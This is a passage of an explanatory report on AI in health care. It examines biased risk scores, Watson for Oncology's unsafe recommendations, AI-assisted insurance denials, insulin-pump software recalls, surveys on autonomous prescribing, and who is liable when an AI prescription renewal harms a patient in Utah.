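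Doctors did little to correct the software. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. The doctors had more information about their patients than the score contained, but eligibility rules limited whom they could enrol.

PBS reports that health systems use the algorithm to score some 100 million people. The study did not measure how many patients got worse because they missed out on a nurse.

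The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company changed the target to a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. This was a test on stored data, and the researchers hoped to include the change in a later version. New York's regulators told UnitedHealth either to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it. The company replied, correctly, that the study had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", but hospitals were using the model to decide who needed help.

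A 2020 STAT investigation, excerpted on Slashdot, found the same problem in several other hospital algorithms. Giving such a score more data can make it worse, according to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. For example, if living far from a hospital lowers patients' costs without making them healthier, adding distance improves the prediction of cost but makes the score a poorer measure of need. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) uses a synthetic version of the data from the original case to test a method for finding groups of patients for whom a score is inaccurate.

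The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (2024) now forbids health care providers to discriminate through such tools. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other characteristics. Because this second duty depends on a tool's inputs, it would cover Impact Pro, whose score ignored race, only because the score used age and sex. The US health department, HHS, confirmed in June 2026 that it still enforces the rule's protections against racial discrimination, after a court struck down the parts on gender identity.

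According to ASTP, the federal office for health technology, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Healthcare Dive reports that 74% of the hospitals using it checked it for bias. Those checks would catch this kind of fault only if the hospitals compared the scores with patients' health as well as their costs.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended treatments to cancer doctors based on the patient details they entered. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, helped to train it. In July 2018 STAT published an investigation, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, based on slides that an IBM Watson Health executive had presented the previous summer. The slides described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations".

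They largely blamed the training. IBM and the hospital had used a small number of invented patients, with treatment recommendations from a few specialists for each type of cancer instead of from guidelines or evidence. Best Practice AI puts the number of specialists at one or two per cancer type. A program trained this way can learn what those doctors prefer but not whether their preferences help patients, because invented patients have no outcomes.

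The system may also have been trained on too few patients with difficult combinations of problems. Silicon Republic describes a test in which it recommended giving a 65-year-old with severe bleeding a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. A fixed rule against giving that drug to patients with severe bleeding could have blocked the recommendation.

Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed that the unsafe recommendations were part of IBM's system testing and had not gone to actual patients (quoted in Advisory Board, 2018). Fortune (2018) also reports that no patients were harmed. Testing is meant to find dangerous advice, and invented cases have an advantage over old records, which are full of outdated treatments. But IBM was promoting the product to hospitals at the time, and the public learned of the errors from internal documents.

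IBM said that 230 hospitals used its cancer and genetics products and that these products had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients. It also said it had released 11 software updates in a year. The company sold much of its Watson Health business in 2022. Nobody appears to have published a count of patients who received worse treatment because of the software.

Watson had also done well on agreement with doctors, the measure Utah now relies on. The Daily Dot mentions a study in which more than 90% of Watson's breast cancer treatment recommendations matched those of one hospital's panel of cancer specialists. As with Doctronic's urgent-care cases, most of those matches may have come from patients for whom the standard treatment was right.

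### nH Predict and payment for rehabilitation

An insurer's decision about whether to pay for care is separate in principle from the decision about what care the patient should have, but it can end treatment that a doctor still recommends. If a doctor thinks an 80-year-old with a broken hip needs two more weeks in a nursing facility and the insurer stops paying on Friday, a family that can't afford the bill has to take her home.

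nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth bought its developer, naviHealth, in 2020. In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued the company over its use of the software in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's insurance for older people. They allege that the tool overrode physicians' decisions, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

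The company denies this. An Optum spokesperson told Becker's Payer Issues that the tool is a guide to what help a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions, and that those decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

Software can control the result even if an employee makes every decision. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a STAT report that managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that allows about five hours either way. Employees would have more room if the goal applied to an average over many patients, but anyone who often disagreed with the software would still miss it. In the experiments on automation bias, by contrast, doctors were free to reject the software's advice.

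The complaint also alleges that more than 90% of appealed denials were overturned, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. These figures are often cited as a 90% error rate, but patients probably appeal when they have a strong case. Taken at face value, the figures show that about 0.18% of denials were wrong (0.9 × 0.2%). Because the other denials were not appealed, the true rate could be anywhere from a fraction of 1% to more than 90%.

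The case has moved slowly. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge granted six of the plaintiffs' seven requests for documents, at least in part. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, considers this a sign that courts may force insurers to disclose how such tools work. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* reports that UnitedHealth needed an extra month, partly because some records went back nearly nine years.

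The next step is class certification, in which the court decides whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence on certification. In August the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a filed-rate defence, which bars damages that would in effect change a price regulators have accepted. In the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs object that the company had known for months that premiums were part of the claim.

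A verdict is unlikely soon, because the court's *Scheduling Order* (2025) allowed trial expert work until April 2027, and the court has since extended other deadlines. The court's March *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) describes the central claim as a breach of the patients' insurance agreements. The plaintiffs could therefore win by showing that the company let software make decisions the company had promised to make another way, without proving that the predictions were medically wrong.

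### Medicare's WISeR trial

The US government is now also testing AI in coverage decisions. In January 2026 Medicare began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, which requires prior authorisation (approval before treatment) for selected services. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* lists the six states involved as Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial is due to run until 2031, according to ACP's *CMS Introduces Prior Authorization Model That Incorporates Artificial Intelligence in the Process* (2025).

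Private companies use AI to help review the requests, but a licensed clinician with relevant expertise must make every refusal, according to the software vendor Kaizen Automation. The value of this review before issue depends on how carefully the clinicians do it. The companies earn a share of the money they save Medicare, which gives them a reason to refuse requests. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) warns that Medicare's earlier use of contingency fees for auditors led to denials and a large backlog of appeals.

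Under WISeR's appeal process, a payment decision can become a treatment decision. After a refusal, a clinic can resubmit the request with a detailed explanation. If it is refused again, the clinic can appeal only after treating the patient and billing Medicare. A clinic that can't risk not being paid for an operation will probably not perform it, and so can't appeal.

Medicare does not appear to have published results from its WISeR trial yet. The available figures come mostly from hospitals and politicians who oppose the trial. The *Snapshot Report* from Sen. Cantwell's office uses data from 16 hospitals in Washington state and reports longer waits for patients. BHM Healthcare Solutions' *Early WISeR Model Data Shows Rising Delays in Medicare Prior Authorization* summarises similar findings from April. Longer waits are plausible because the trial adds a step before treatment, but the delays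 may come from that step and not from the AI. To separate the two, Medicare would have to compare WISeR with prior authorisation by people alone.

In June, members of Congress asked Medicare for each state's approval, refusal and appeal figures and for decision times, according to Rep. DelBene's office (2026). Those figures would show how often WISeR refuses requests, but not how many of the refusals were wrong. The trial may also end early, because a bill introduced in December 2025 would ban it, and Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* describes another possible route to repeal.

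### Insulin pumps and their apps

Automated insulin systems improved glucose control in randomised trials, but manufacturers have had to recall several of them. In the US, a recall can involve correcting software as well as returning a product. The FDA's most serious class of recall is for faults that may cause serious injury or death.

The largest recent injury count came from a phone app. In 2024 Tandem found that version 2.7 of its iPhone app could crash and restart repeatedly, draining the connected insulin pump's battery. The pump stopped delivering insulin when the battery died. *More Than 200 Insulin Pump Users Injured After App Causes Malfunction* reports 224 injuries, no deaths and a recall of nearly 86,000 apps. Tandem fixed the fault with an update, according to Popular Science's *FDA issues recall for diabetes app after over 200 reported injuries*.

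Tandem's smaller Mobi pump had the opposite problem, a safety check that was too sensitive. The pump could wrongly detect a motor failure, stop delivering insulin and cut its connection to the glucose sensor. Mugglehead, citing the FDA, reports four serious injuries and no deaths among more than 17,700 pumps with the faulty software.

Insulet recalled Omnipod pods, the small insulin pumps that patients wear on their skin, because some could leak. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* lists the automated Omnipod 5 among the affected products. Insulet had reported 24 serious injuries and no deaths by 20 May 2026, according to Webull.

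According to beudamed, a medical device database, the dosing program cannot detect a leak directly. It reacts only when glucose stays high despite the maximum insulin it is allowed to give. Until then, it may count the lost insulin as received. In the earlier example of a patient after lunch, the program started from a correction of 3 units, subtracted the 1.5 units still working and gave 60% of the remainder, or 0.9 units. If those 1.5 units had leaked out, the program should have subtracted nothing and given 60% of 3 units, or 1.8 units. The patient would instead get 0.9 units, some of which might also leak.

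A 2026 fault affected the iLet, the bionic pancreas that Russell and colleagues had tested. With two versions of its software, readings from one type of sensor could arrive late, causing the device to switch to dosing without the sensor. According to an FDA recall record, it still gave background and mealtime insulin but stopped correcting high glucose or cutting back for low glucose unless the patient entered a finger-prick reading. This fallback was meant to keep patients safe when a sensor failed, but here a software fault triggered it. The FDA gives the cause as "software change control", meaning how a company manages changes to its programs, and the remedy was another update.

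None of these faults was in the dosing formula. A prescribing agent will also depend on apps, networks and other companies' products, and testing its medical knowledge will not show how those fail.

### How often clinicians make prescribing errors

Dividing reported injuries by products gives about one injury for every 380 Tandem apps and one for every 4,400 Mobi pumps. These aren't true injury rates, because many people don't report their injuries and the Mobi figure includes only serious ones. Nobody has published a reliable count of Watson's wrong recommendations or nH Predict's wrong denials, so even a rough rate can't be calculated for either.

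Software failures are also better documented than doctors' errors. These failures came to light through an unusually complete set of data, internal slides, a lawsuit and mandatory reports to the FDA. A doctor who renews the wrong drug for one patient rarely leaves such evidence. But hospitals used the cost-based score on millions of people before anyone outside the company showed what was wrong with it, so other software may have undiscovered faults.

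A fair comparison needs an error rate for clinicians, but published rates vary. *Prevalence and economic burden of medication errors in the NHS in England* (2018) found 36 studies with rates from 0.2% to 90.6%. Much of the variation comes from definitions, since some studies count only errors reported after an incident and others count every incomplete prescription. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Rates of medication errors similar across countries* describes an international review in which most rates in primary care were between 6% and 8%.

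One of the sounder estimates comes from a 2012 study of English general practices by Avery and colleagues, who checked patients' records rather than relying on error reports. They found a prescribing or monitoring error in 4.9% of prescription items (confidence interval 4.4% to 5.4%) and in 12% of patients. Most errors were mild or moderate, but about one item in 550 had a severe one. *Hospital-wide interventions for reducing or preventing in-hospital prescribing errors* (2025) notes that error rates in hospitals have remained largely unchanged in practice, although some remedies worked in trials.

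The English study's 4.9% is not directly comparable with Utah's 9%, the share of renewals recommended by Doctronic's software for which physicians wanted more information first. A request for more information does not always indicate an error, and the English study counted initial prescriptions as well as renewals. Its definition of an error would still suit a test of renewals, because it includes failing to monitor a drug. Renewing the 61-year-old woman's lisinopril without an up-to-date kidney test could therefore count as an error, whether a doctor or a program renewed it.

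Reviewers could apply that definition to both sets of prescriptions without knowing who had issued each one. They would need about 8,000 prescriptions in each set to distinguish an error rate of 4.9% from one of 4%. Detecting a small difference in serious harm would require a million or more patients per group.

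## What clinicians and patients say they would accept

Prescribing software that made no more errors than doctors would still help few patients if doctors or patients would not accept it. Most surveys about acceptance concern diagnosis or AI in general, but LaRocco and colleagues asked specifically about prescribing without a clinician's approval. Most of the clinicians who answered opposed nearly every version of it.

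### A survey of 136 prescribers

The respondents were 136 American prescribers, three-quarters of them physicians and most of the others nurse practitioners. They came mostly from one university-associated hospital system, and 86% already used AI at work. They could support AI agents prescribing "without requiring clinician sign-off", oppose it or stay neutral.

The most popular use was renewing low-risk drugs for patients without complex medical problems, which 23.5% of respondents supported. Support fell to 14% for complex patients. About 5% or fewer supported renewals of high-risk drugs or initial prescriptions of any kind, and more than 83% opposed each of these. There were so few respondents that, with sampling error alone, true support for the most popular use could be anywhere from about 17% to 31%. The questionnaire also didn't define a low-risk drug, so clinicians may have been thinking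 of drugs as different as a skin cream and lisinopril.

The survey then described a system that escalates a case when its confidence falls below a threshold. Two-thirds of respondents (67.4%) chose the strongest answer, that they would not permit AI to prescribe without such a mechanism. People who would not permit AI to prescribe at all probably chose this answer too, because the questionnaire had no separate answer for them. At least 44% of respondents (67.4 − 23.5) chose it but had not supported even the easiest renewals earlier. Some of them might accept those renewals with escalation in place, but the survey did not repeat the earlier question, so it can't show how much support escalation would add.

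Respondents also rated the safety of two agents on a five-point scale, where 3 meant about as safe as an agent that never escalates. The "calibrated" agent averaged 3.71 and the "uncalibrated" one 2.06, so clinicians considered badly calibrated escalation less safe than none. They may have feared false reassurance, but the published questionnaire includes no explanation of calibration, so they may also have rated the second agent lower because "uncalibrated" sounds like a defect.

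Only 5.3% of respondents wanted the AI company to set the threshold for escalation. About 60% chose a regulator, an independent clinical board or a body that includes patients, though no single option had a majority. Utah's contract with Doctronic gives only general instructions about when to escalate, which seems to leave most of this decision to the company.

### Who the clinicians blamed

LaRocco and colleagues also described four cases in which an agent issued an initial prescription and the patient had a serious reaction. In two of them, the agent neither reported its confidence nor escalated the case. In the other two it did both, and the clinician agreed with the prescription and documented why. The agent's confidence was low in one case of each pair and high in the other. Respondents rated how responsible the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the overseeing clinician and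 the patient were, on a scale from 0 to 5.

On average, respondents gave the three organisations more responsibility than they gave the two individuals in all four cases. The gap was smallest when an unsure agent had escalated and the clinician had agreed. Respondents gave patients the least responsibility in every case, although they knew the patients had consented to the use of AI. When the agent had not escalated, respondents gave the company 0.29 points more responsibility if the agent had been confident than if it had been unsure.

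Averaging the clinician's rating with the patient's makes individuals look less responsible than the clinician alone. In an invented example, the company is rated 3 for responsibility, the regulator 2, the health system 3, the clinician 4 and the patient 0.5. The organisations average 2.7 and the individuals 2.25, even though the clinician has the highest rating.

LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept more responsibility when a system reveals its uncertainty. Respondents did assign more responsibility to clinicians who had agreed with an unsure agent than to those who had agreed with a confident one, but the difference was only 0.16 points. The difference between cases with and without escalation was larger, but it may only show that respondents held people responsible for their own decisions, since the clinician had approved the prescription in the escalated cases and had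 no chance to stop it in the others. Some respondents wanted none of this responsibility. One wrote that if clinicians were liable at all, they "would never want to use AI", and another wanted to be paid for taking on the liability.

### Whether the safeguards leave any autonomy

LaRocco and colleagues say autonomous prescribing needs at least three safeguards: escalation based on calibrated confidence, different handling of ambiguous and unfamiliar cases, and a traceable record of the reasoning behind each decision. They argue that a system with all three lacks much of what people usually mean by autonomy.

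How many prescriptions a clinician reviews depends on how often the system escalates. Doctronic's software escalated 28% of requests in its first five months. If that rate held after physicians stopped approving each case, 720 of every 1,000 requests would lead to prescriptions no clinician had approved. A record of the software's reasoning would help investigators afterwards but would not bring a clinician into the decision. Insulin pumps already stop or switch to a safe routine when something goes wrong, but they still choose doses all day without anyone's approval.

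The argument is stronger for initial prescriptions. Several drugs are often reasonable choices for a new patient, so a system that referred every ambiguous choice to a clinician would make few decisions on its own. With the same safeguards, it could still make many decisions for stable patients on a narrow formulary.

LaRocco and colleagues discuss the objection that a narrow formulary and cautious design might be enough, since doctors already use drugs that work for reasons nobody fully understands. They reply that software with the power to prescribe needs some signal in each case for when to stop. This is reasonable, but a rule that escalates anyone without a recent kidney test would provide such a signal without a confidence score. The survey shows that many clinicians want these three safeguards, but not that they are the minimum needed to keep patients safe.

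### Physicians in China and the United States

Chinese physicians answered much more favourably in a survey whose protocol Shen and colleagues published while it was under way. *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription* reported in June 2026 that 78% of 2,708 internists and surgeons expected to be ready to use prescribing AI within five years. When asked where its use should start, 74% chose situations with standard treatment guidelines, 55% chose decisions about continuing a patient's current treatment, and 44% chose decisions that depend on many variables. Only 11% chose staff shortages, which are a main argument for Utah's pilots.

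But the Chinese physicians were answering a different question, because they had first watched a 50-second video in which every AI prescription depended on a physician's approval. A doctor could welcome such a system and still oppose AI prescribing without sign-off. The Chinese physicians were also predicting their own readiness up to five years ahead, whereas the American clinicians said what they supported now. 66% of the Chinese physicians valued their own autonomy above the AI's efficacy, which suggests that many would want to keep the final say.

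The circumstances may also have encouraged favourable answers. The video mentioned that AI was a priority in China's next five-year plan and might bring productivity gains. Hospital administrators helped select the participants and knew who attended. Representatives of the research team, which had developed the transplant system daGOAT, were in the room to explain the questions. The team kept individual answers confidential, but some doctors may still have been reluctant to sound hostile to a national priority.

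In one survey, doctors who used medical AI heavily had about three times the odds of belonging to the more optimistic of two groups the researchers identified. The paper concludes that differences in exposure cause the differences in optimism. A single survey can't show this, because doctors who are already optimistic may be the first to try new tools.

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 1,692 US physicians answered questions about AI in their work, but the published results include nothing on autonomous prescribing. According to the summary, over 80% use AI professionally, but that includes the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. 72% named at least one use. The most common was summarising research and standards of care (39%), and 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. Three-quarters thought AI helped them care for patients,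 but doctors who like software that summarises research may not want it to prescribe.

In the survey, 88% of physicians said it was important that a trusted organisation validate an AI tool's safety and efficacy and monitor it over time, and 85% wanted to be consulted about, or responsible for, adopting AI. When physicians ranked seven regulatory measures by how much each would increase their trust and likelihood of adopting AI, clear liability rules came first and telling patients about AI came last.

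Many doctors also want evidence from patients like their own. Nearly half of the Chinese physicians said it was important for a model's developers to use data from such patients. Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, found a similar demand for local validation in interviews with 22 professionals. These professionals saw AI as an aid to their judgement and worried about its advice on drug doses and interactions.

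### What patients want

Disclosure matters much more to patients than the American physicians' ranking might suggest. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 72% of whom said it was extremely or very important that health care providers disclose when they use AI. Sixty-four percent wanted to know if AI orders prescription refills from a pharmacy, 81% if it makes a diagnosis, and 56% if it schedules an appointment.

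This question comes closer to autonomous prescribing than any other in these patient surveys, but it is about disclosure, not acceptance. A patient may want to know that software is handling a refill and still be happy with it. Pew also treats ordering refills as an administrative task, so respondents may have imagined software sending a form to the pharmacy after a doctor had approved it. It would be more useful to ask patients whether they would let software decide to continue their blood pressure drug, and what they would do if it refused.

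Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Most of their questions concerned diagnosis or AI in general. Asked who should make a diagnosis if AI and physicians were about equally accurate, 72.9% of patients wanted them to work together, with the physician making the final decision. Only 6.6% wanted physicians to diagnose alone, and 4.4% wanted AI to.

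The sickest patients were the most wary. Among those in very poor health, 26% would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for them, compared with 50% of those in very good health. People who need many regular drugs may therefore be less willing to use prescribing software than the average adult. But the survey dates from 2023, when patients had much less experience of capable chatbots.

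### How wording and recruitment affect the answers

In Busch and colleagues' survey, only 4.4% of patients wanted AI to diagnose alone, but 42.9% would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision. These results are compatible because the first question offered a physician as accurate as the AI, and most people will choose to have a doctor as well if they give up nothing by doing so. The second question mentioned no alternative to the AI.

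| Survey | What the question said about the clinician | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LaRocco and colleagues | No sign-off required | 23.5% support low-risk renewals for uncomplicated patients |
| *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription* | Judges whether the prescription is acceptable | 78% expect to be ready within five years |
| Busch and colleagues, diagnosis | As accurate as the AI | 4.4% want AI alone |
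| Busch and colleagues, vital decision | Not mentioned | 42.9% would trust a highly accurate AI |

Survey questions about renewals usually omit what happens if software doesn't renew the prescription. A patient might prefer her own doctor to software but prefer software to three weeks without lisinopril. None of the surveys in the table gave respondents a choice between software and going without their medication.

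Researchers can measure the effect of such details by varying them at random. In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson, Woods and colleagues, 2023), 2,675 people read about a case with eight features, each with two versions. For example, the patient might have leukaemia or sleep apnoea. The versions were assigned at random, so researchers could attribute consistent differences in people's answers to the wording. According to Busch and colleagues, the severity of the disease made no significant difference. A similar experiment on renewals could vary the drug, the wait for a doctor and whether a clinician reviews the prescription before or after it is issued.

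MLO's *Factors influencing public confidence in AI-driven healthcare* (2026) describes a survey of 3,000 US adults in which trust rose with the AI's performance, regulatory approval and a clinician's involvement. A company could therefore gain trust by advertising that doctors review its prescriptions, even if those doctors catch few errors.

Who chooses to answer can also change a survey's result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 of 1,000 clinicians support automated renewals. If 10% of the supporters and 20% of the others answer an emailed survey, 40 of the 160 replies will be favourable, and support will appear to be 25% instead of 40%. LaRocco and colleagues, who recruited through email lists, acknowledge that their results probably lean somewhat negative. In a poll by the physician Robert Pearl, nearly half of the readers who responded supported Utah's pilot outright or with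 reservations, and only 11% opposed it entirely. These readers had chosen both to read his writing and to vote, so they are no more representative than the hospital staff.

Doctors also have a professional interest in whether renewals are automated. Automation could spare them unpaid paperwork, but they could also lose paid visits and control over treatment, and could owe a lot of money if the law holds them liable. Their objections may still be right, and some can be checked. The American College of Physicians wants Utah's licensing board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe, effective and equitable. A good trial could largely meet that condition. The college also requires "appropriate physician oversight", which could mean anything from checking a monthly sample to approving every case.

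### What people do when they have the choice

What people say about AI in their care doesn't always predict whether they will use it. In a poll of 1,007 US adults for the Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026), 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. Yet 51% had relied on AI for important health decisions without consulting a professional. People may trust a chatbot they chose themselves more than software a hospital chose.

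Estimates of use also vary. West Health (2026) reports that one in four US adults had used AI for health information or advice. The Ohio State figure was twice as high, even though it was for a seemingly more serious use. More than half of the users in the West Health survey consulted AI before or after seeing a doctor, so many used it in addition to ordinary care.

Acceptance has often been high where software already makes treatment decisions, as with daGOAT and automated insulin pumps. But doctors using daGOAT could veto its decisions, and the long-term data on the pumps left out people who stopped using them within the year. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has received anecdotal praise for Doctronic's round-the-clock availability and support for several languages, and some pharmacists find it convenient. People who send feedback may not be typical, and those who never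 tried the service are not represented.

Patients usually can't tell whether a renewal was right, so their acceptance is not evidence of safety. Clinicians know more about what can go wrong, but few have seen autonomous prescribing in operation, so their opposition is not evidence of its error rate. They can still identify risks worth testing. One of LaRocco and colleagues' respondents pointed out that clinicians who no longer see refill requests may lose track of which patients are due for a follow-up. Utah could check this by comparing the share of Doctronic's users who have seen a clinician in the past year with the share among similar patients who renew through a clinic.

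## Who answers when a patient is harmed

The clinicians in LaRocco and colleagues' survey put most of the responsibility for a bad reaction on organisations. But to get compensation in the US, a patient has to prove a separate case against each person or company they sue, and each case depends on what a clinician did before the patient received the drug.

A hypothetical 81-year-old man with atrial fibrillation takes apixaban, an anticoagulant that lowers his risk of a stroke but makes bleeding more likely. His doctor put him on 5 mg twice a day when he was 78. Doctors usually halve that dose for patients who are 80 or older and have a creatinine of at least 1.5 mg/dL. His kidneys have got worse, but his last blood test, 14 months ago, looked normal. He has also started taking naproxen, a painkiller that adds to the risk of bleeding. An AI system renews the old dose for 90 days without asking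 about painkillers or requiring a newer test. Five weeks later he is in intensive care with a bleeding stomach ulcer.

### Proving that the renewal caused the bleed

Malpractice is negligence by a health professional. The patient has to show that the professional owed him a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably careful colleague, and harmed him as a result. In a product liability claim, he has to show that the software was defective, usually because of its design or inadequate warnings, and that the defect harmed him.

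Both claims require proof of causation, which is difficult because apixaban causes some serious bleeds even at the right dose. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 patients like him would bleed seriously within a year on the right dose without naproxen, and 75 on the wrong dose with it. The error then accounts for 45 of the 75 bleeds:

probability that the error caused the bleed = (risk with error − risk without it) ÷ risk with error = 45 ÷ 75 = 60%

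Civil courts generally require a probability above 50%, so he could win. If the error had raised the number of bleeds only from 30 to 50 per 1,000 patients, the probability that it caused his bleed would be 40% and he would probably lose, even though the error would have injured 20 of those patients. Some states allow compensation for a lost chance of a better outcome, which might help him.

### If a clinician approved the renewal

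Existing law fits this arrangement best. The clinician who approved the order prescribed the drug and owed the patient a duty of care. An expert witness would have to testify that a careful clinician would have asked for a newer kidney test. The expert could cite the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which proposed requiring current laboratory results and a question about new painkillers before any apixaban refill. The clinician could reply that many competent colleagues approve renewals from a queue with no more checking. This defense might succeed, because the legal standard depends heavily on what the profession normally does. Courts have not settled whether relying on well-tested software counts as reasonable care, or whether overriding it could be negligent.

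A health system is usually liable for its employees' negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong. If the clinician was a contractor, as many telehealth doctors are, the patient may have to show that the health system controlled the clinician's work or presented the clinician as its own. The patient could also claim that the health system itself was negligent, for instance because it bought the software without testing it or gave reviewers five seconds for each case.

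The developer would be the hardest to sue, because it can argue that a doctor made the decision. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Many states also have a "learned intermediary" rule for drugs and devices, under which a manufacturer that properly warns the doctor does not have to warn the patient.

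The law is also unsettled on whether software is a product. Some courts have treated it as a service or as information, which product liability law does not cover. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of Character.AI, the chatbot service that Pennsylvania later sued. If a court treats the prescribing software as a product, the patient has a fairly good argument that its design was defective, because a rule blocking apixaban renewals without a recent creatinine result would have been cheap and obvious.

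### If a clinician checked it afterwards

The patient's case against the reviewer depends on timing. Suppose the patient collected the tablets on Monday and a clinician reviewed the renewal on Thursday without noticing the problem. A phone call that day could have prevented a bleed five weeks later. If he had bled on Wednesday, a claim over the review would fail because it could not have helped him.

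The reviewing doctor may also deny owing the patient any duty. A doctor who checks renewals to protect individual patients probably owes one, but a doctor who reads a batch of old cases to measure the software's accuracy may not. States disagree about whether doctors owe a duty to patients whose care they influence without meeting them. In 2019 Minnesota's highest court allowed a claim against a hospital doctor who had only discussed the patient by telephone, but many states require a doctor-patient relationship.

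The health system could be negligent if it let reviews pile up for weeks, or if it allowed a 90-day supply of a risky drug before anyone had reviewed the case. A claim against the developer becomes easier to make because no doctor reviewed the prescription before the software sent it to the pharmacy.

### If no clinician saw it

A prescription issued by software may still carry a doctor's name. Because the doctor never opened the patient's file, the patient would have to show that the doctor was careless in letting the software prescribe under that name, rather than that the doctor missed something in the file. A doctor might be careless in a similar way by signing a standing order for untrained staff. The health system would face a similar claim over its decision to deploy the software. The rule that makes employers liable for their employees doesn't directly help the patient, because the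 law treats software as a tool, not an employee.

The company is the obvious defendant, but the standard it has to meet is unsettled. Michelle Mello told Marketplace that courts have not worked this out, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet" (Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026)). If courts hold the company to the standard of a careful doctor, the patient need only show that such a doctor would not have renewed the drug. If they judge it as a software company, the patient will have to examine how it designed and tested the system, which means obtaining internal documents and paying technical experts. The company would find it harder to use the Alabama developer's defence, because Doctronic advertises on its customer page, *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, that "a human physician does not need to approve each individual renewal".

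In Utah each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. Suppose the damages are $600,000 and a jury assigns 50% of the fault to the company, 30% to the named doctor's practice and 20% to the patient, for ignoring the naproxen packet's warning about blood thinners. The company owes $300,000 and the practice $180,000. If the practice can't pay, the patient can't collect that $180,000 from the company, as he could in some other states.

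### Liability terms in Utah

A patient who uses one of Utah's services must also accept the company's terms. In March 2026 Stanford Law School noted that Doctronic's terms disclaimed liability for the system. The state's contract with Doctronic left patients' legal remedies intact but did not bar the company from limiting them through its terms.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reviewed those terms in May and found a clause saying the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The same section denied any doctor-patient relationship and capped each claim at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would nearly always be $200. The office proposed removing the waiver and lifting the cap for the pilot, because the company was in effect exercising clinical judgement.

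Doctronic has since changed the terms, apparently by June. Nolla's contract with the state goes further and bans such limits in advance:

| | Doctronic's terms in May | Doctronic's current terms for Utah renewals | Terms Nolla may use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malpractice | Company not liable | Waiver removed; each renewal is the named doctor's practice of medicine | No disclaimer of liability for physical, medical or legal harm |
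| Most the company will pay | $200 or six months' fees | The limits of the relevant insurance | No limit on that liability |

The current version of Doctronic's *Terms of Service* is much better for patients, but it replaces one cap with another and does not state the insurance limits. The new cap matters most if a single fault injures many people. Suppose a bad software update leads to 40 bleeds with damages of $500,000 each, and the policy pays at most $3 million for all claims in a year. Each patient would get $75,000 from the company, or 15% of the damages. The terms also exclude punitive and indirect damages where the law allows.

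Patients must take disputes with Doctronic to individual arbitration unless they opt out by post within 30 days. Arbitrators' decisions are usually private and do not bind courts, so a seriously injured patient could receive a payment while the open legal questions remain unsettled. The arbitration clause covers disputes between the patient and the company, so a claim against the doctor's practice might still reach a court.

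Nolla's contract is stronger than Doctronic's on customer terms, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can review before launch. But Nolla's clause preserving the right to sue mentions only people who are "physically harmed", while Doctronic's covers anyone harmed.

### Whether consent shifts responsibility

A patient who agrees to treatment accepts the risks that remain when clinicians act carefully, but not normally the risk of carelessness. In 1963, California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a waiver that a hospital had made a patient sign on admission, partly because people who need care are in no position to bargain. Many other states take a similar view.

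Patients may also consent to AI without knowing the risks. Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires it to show patients a notice about AI, but the notice does not have to include the system's error rate or the possibility that nobody has seen a recent blood test. If the man with the bleeding ulcer clicked "I agree" after reading only the required notice, he agreed to deal with a machine but had no way to judge the risk.

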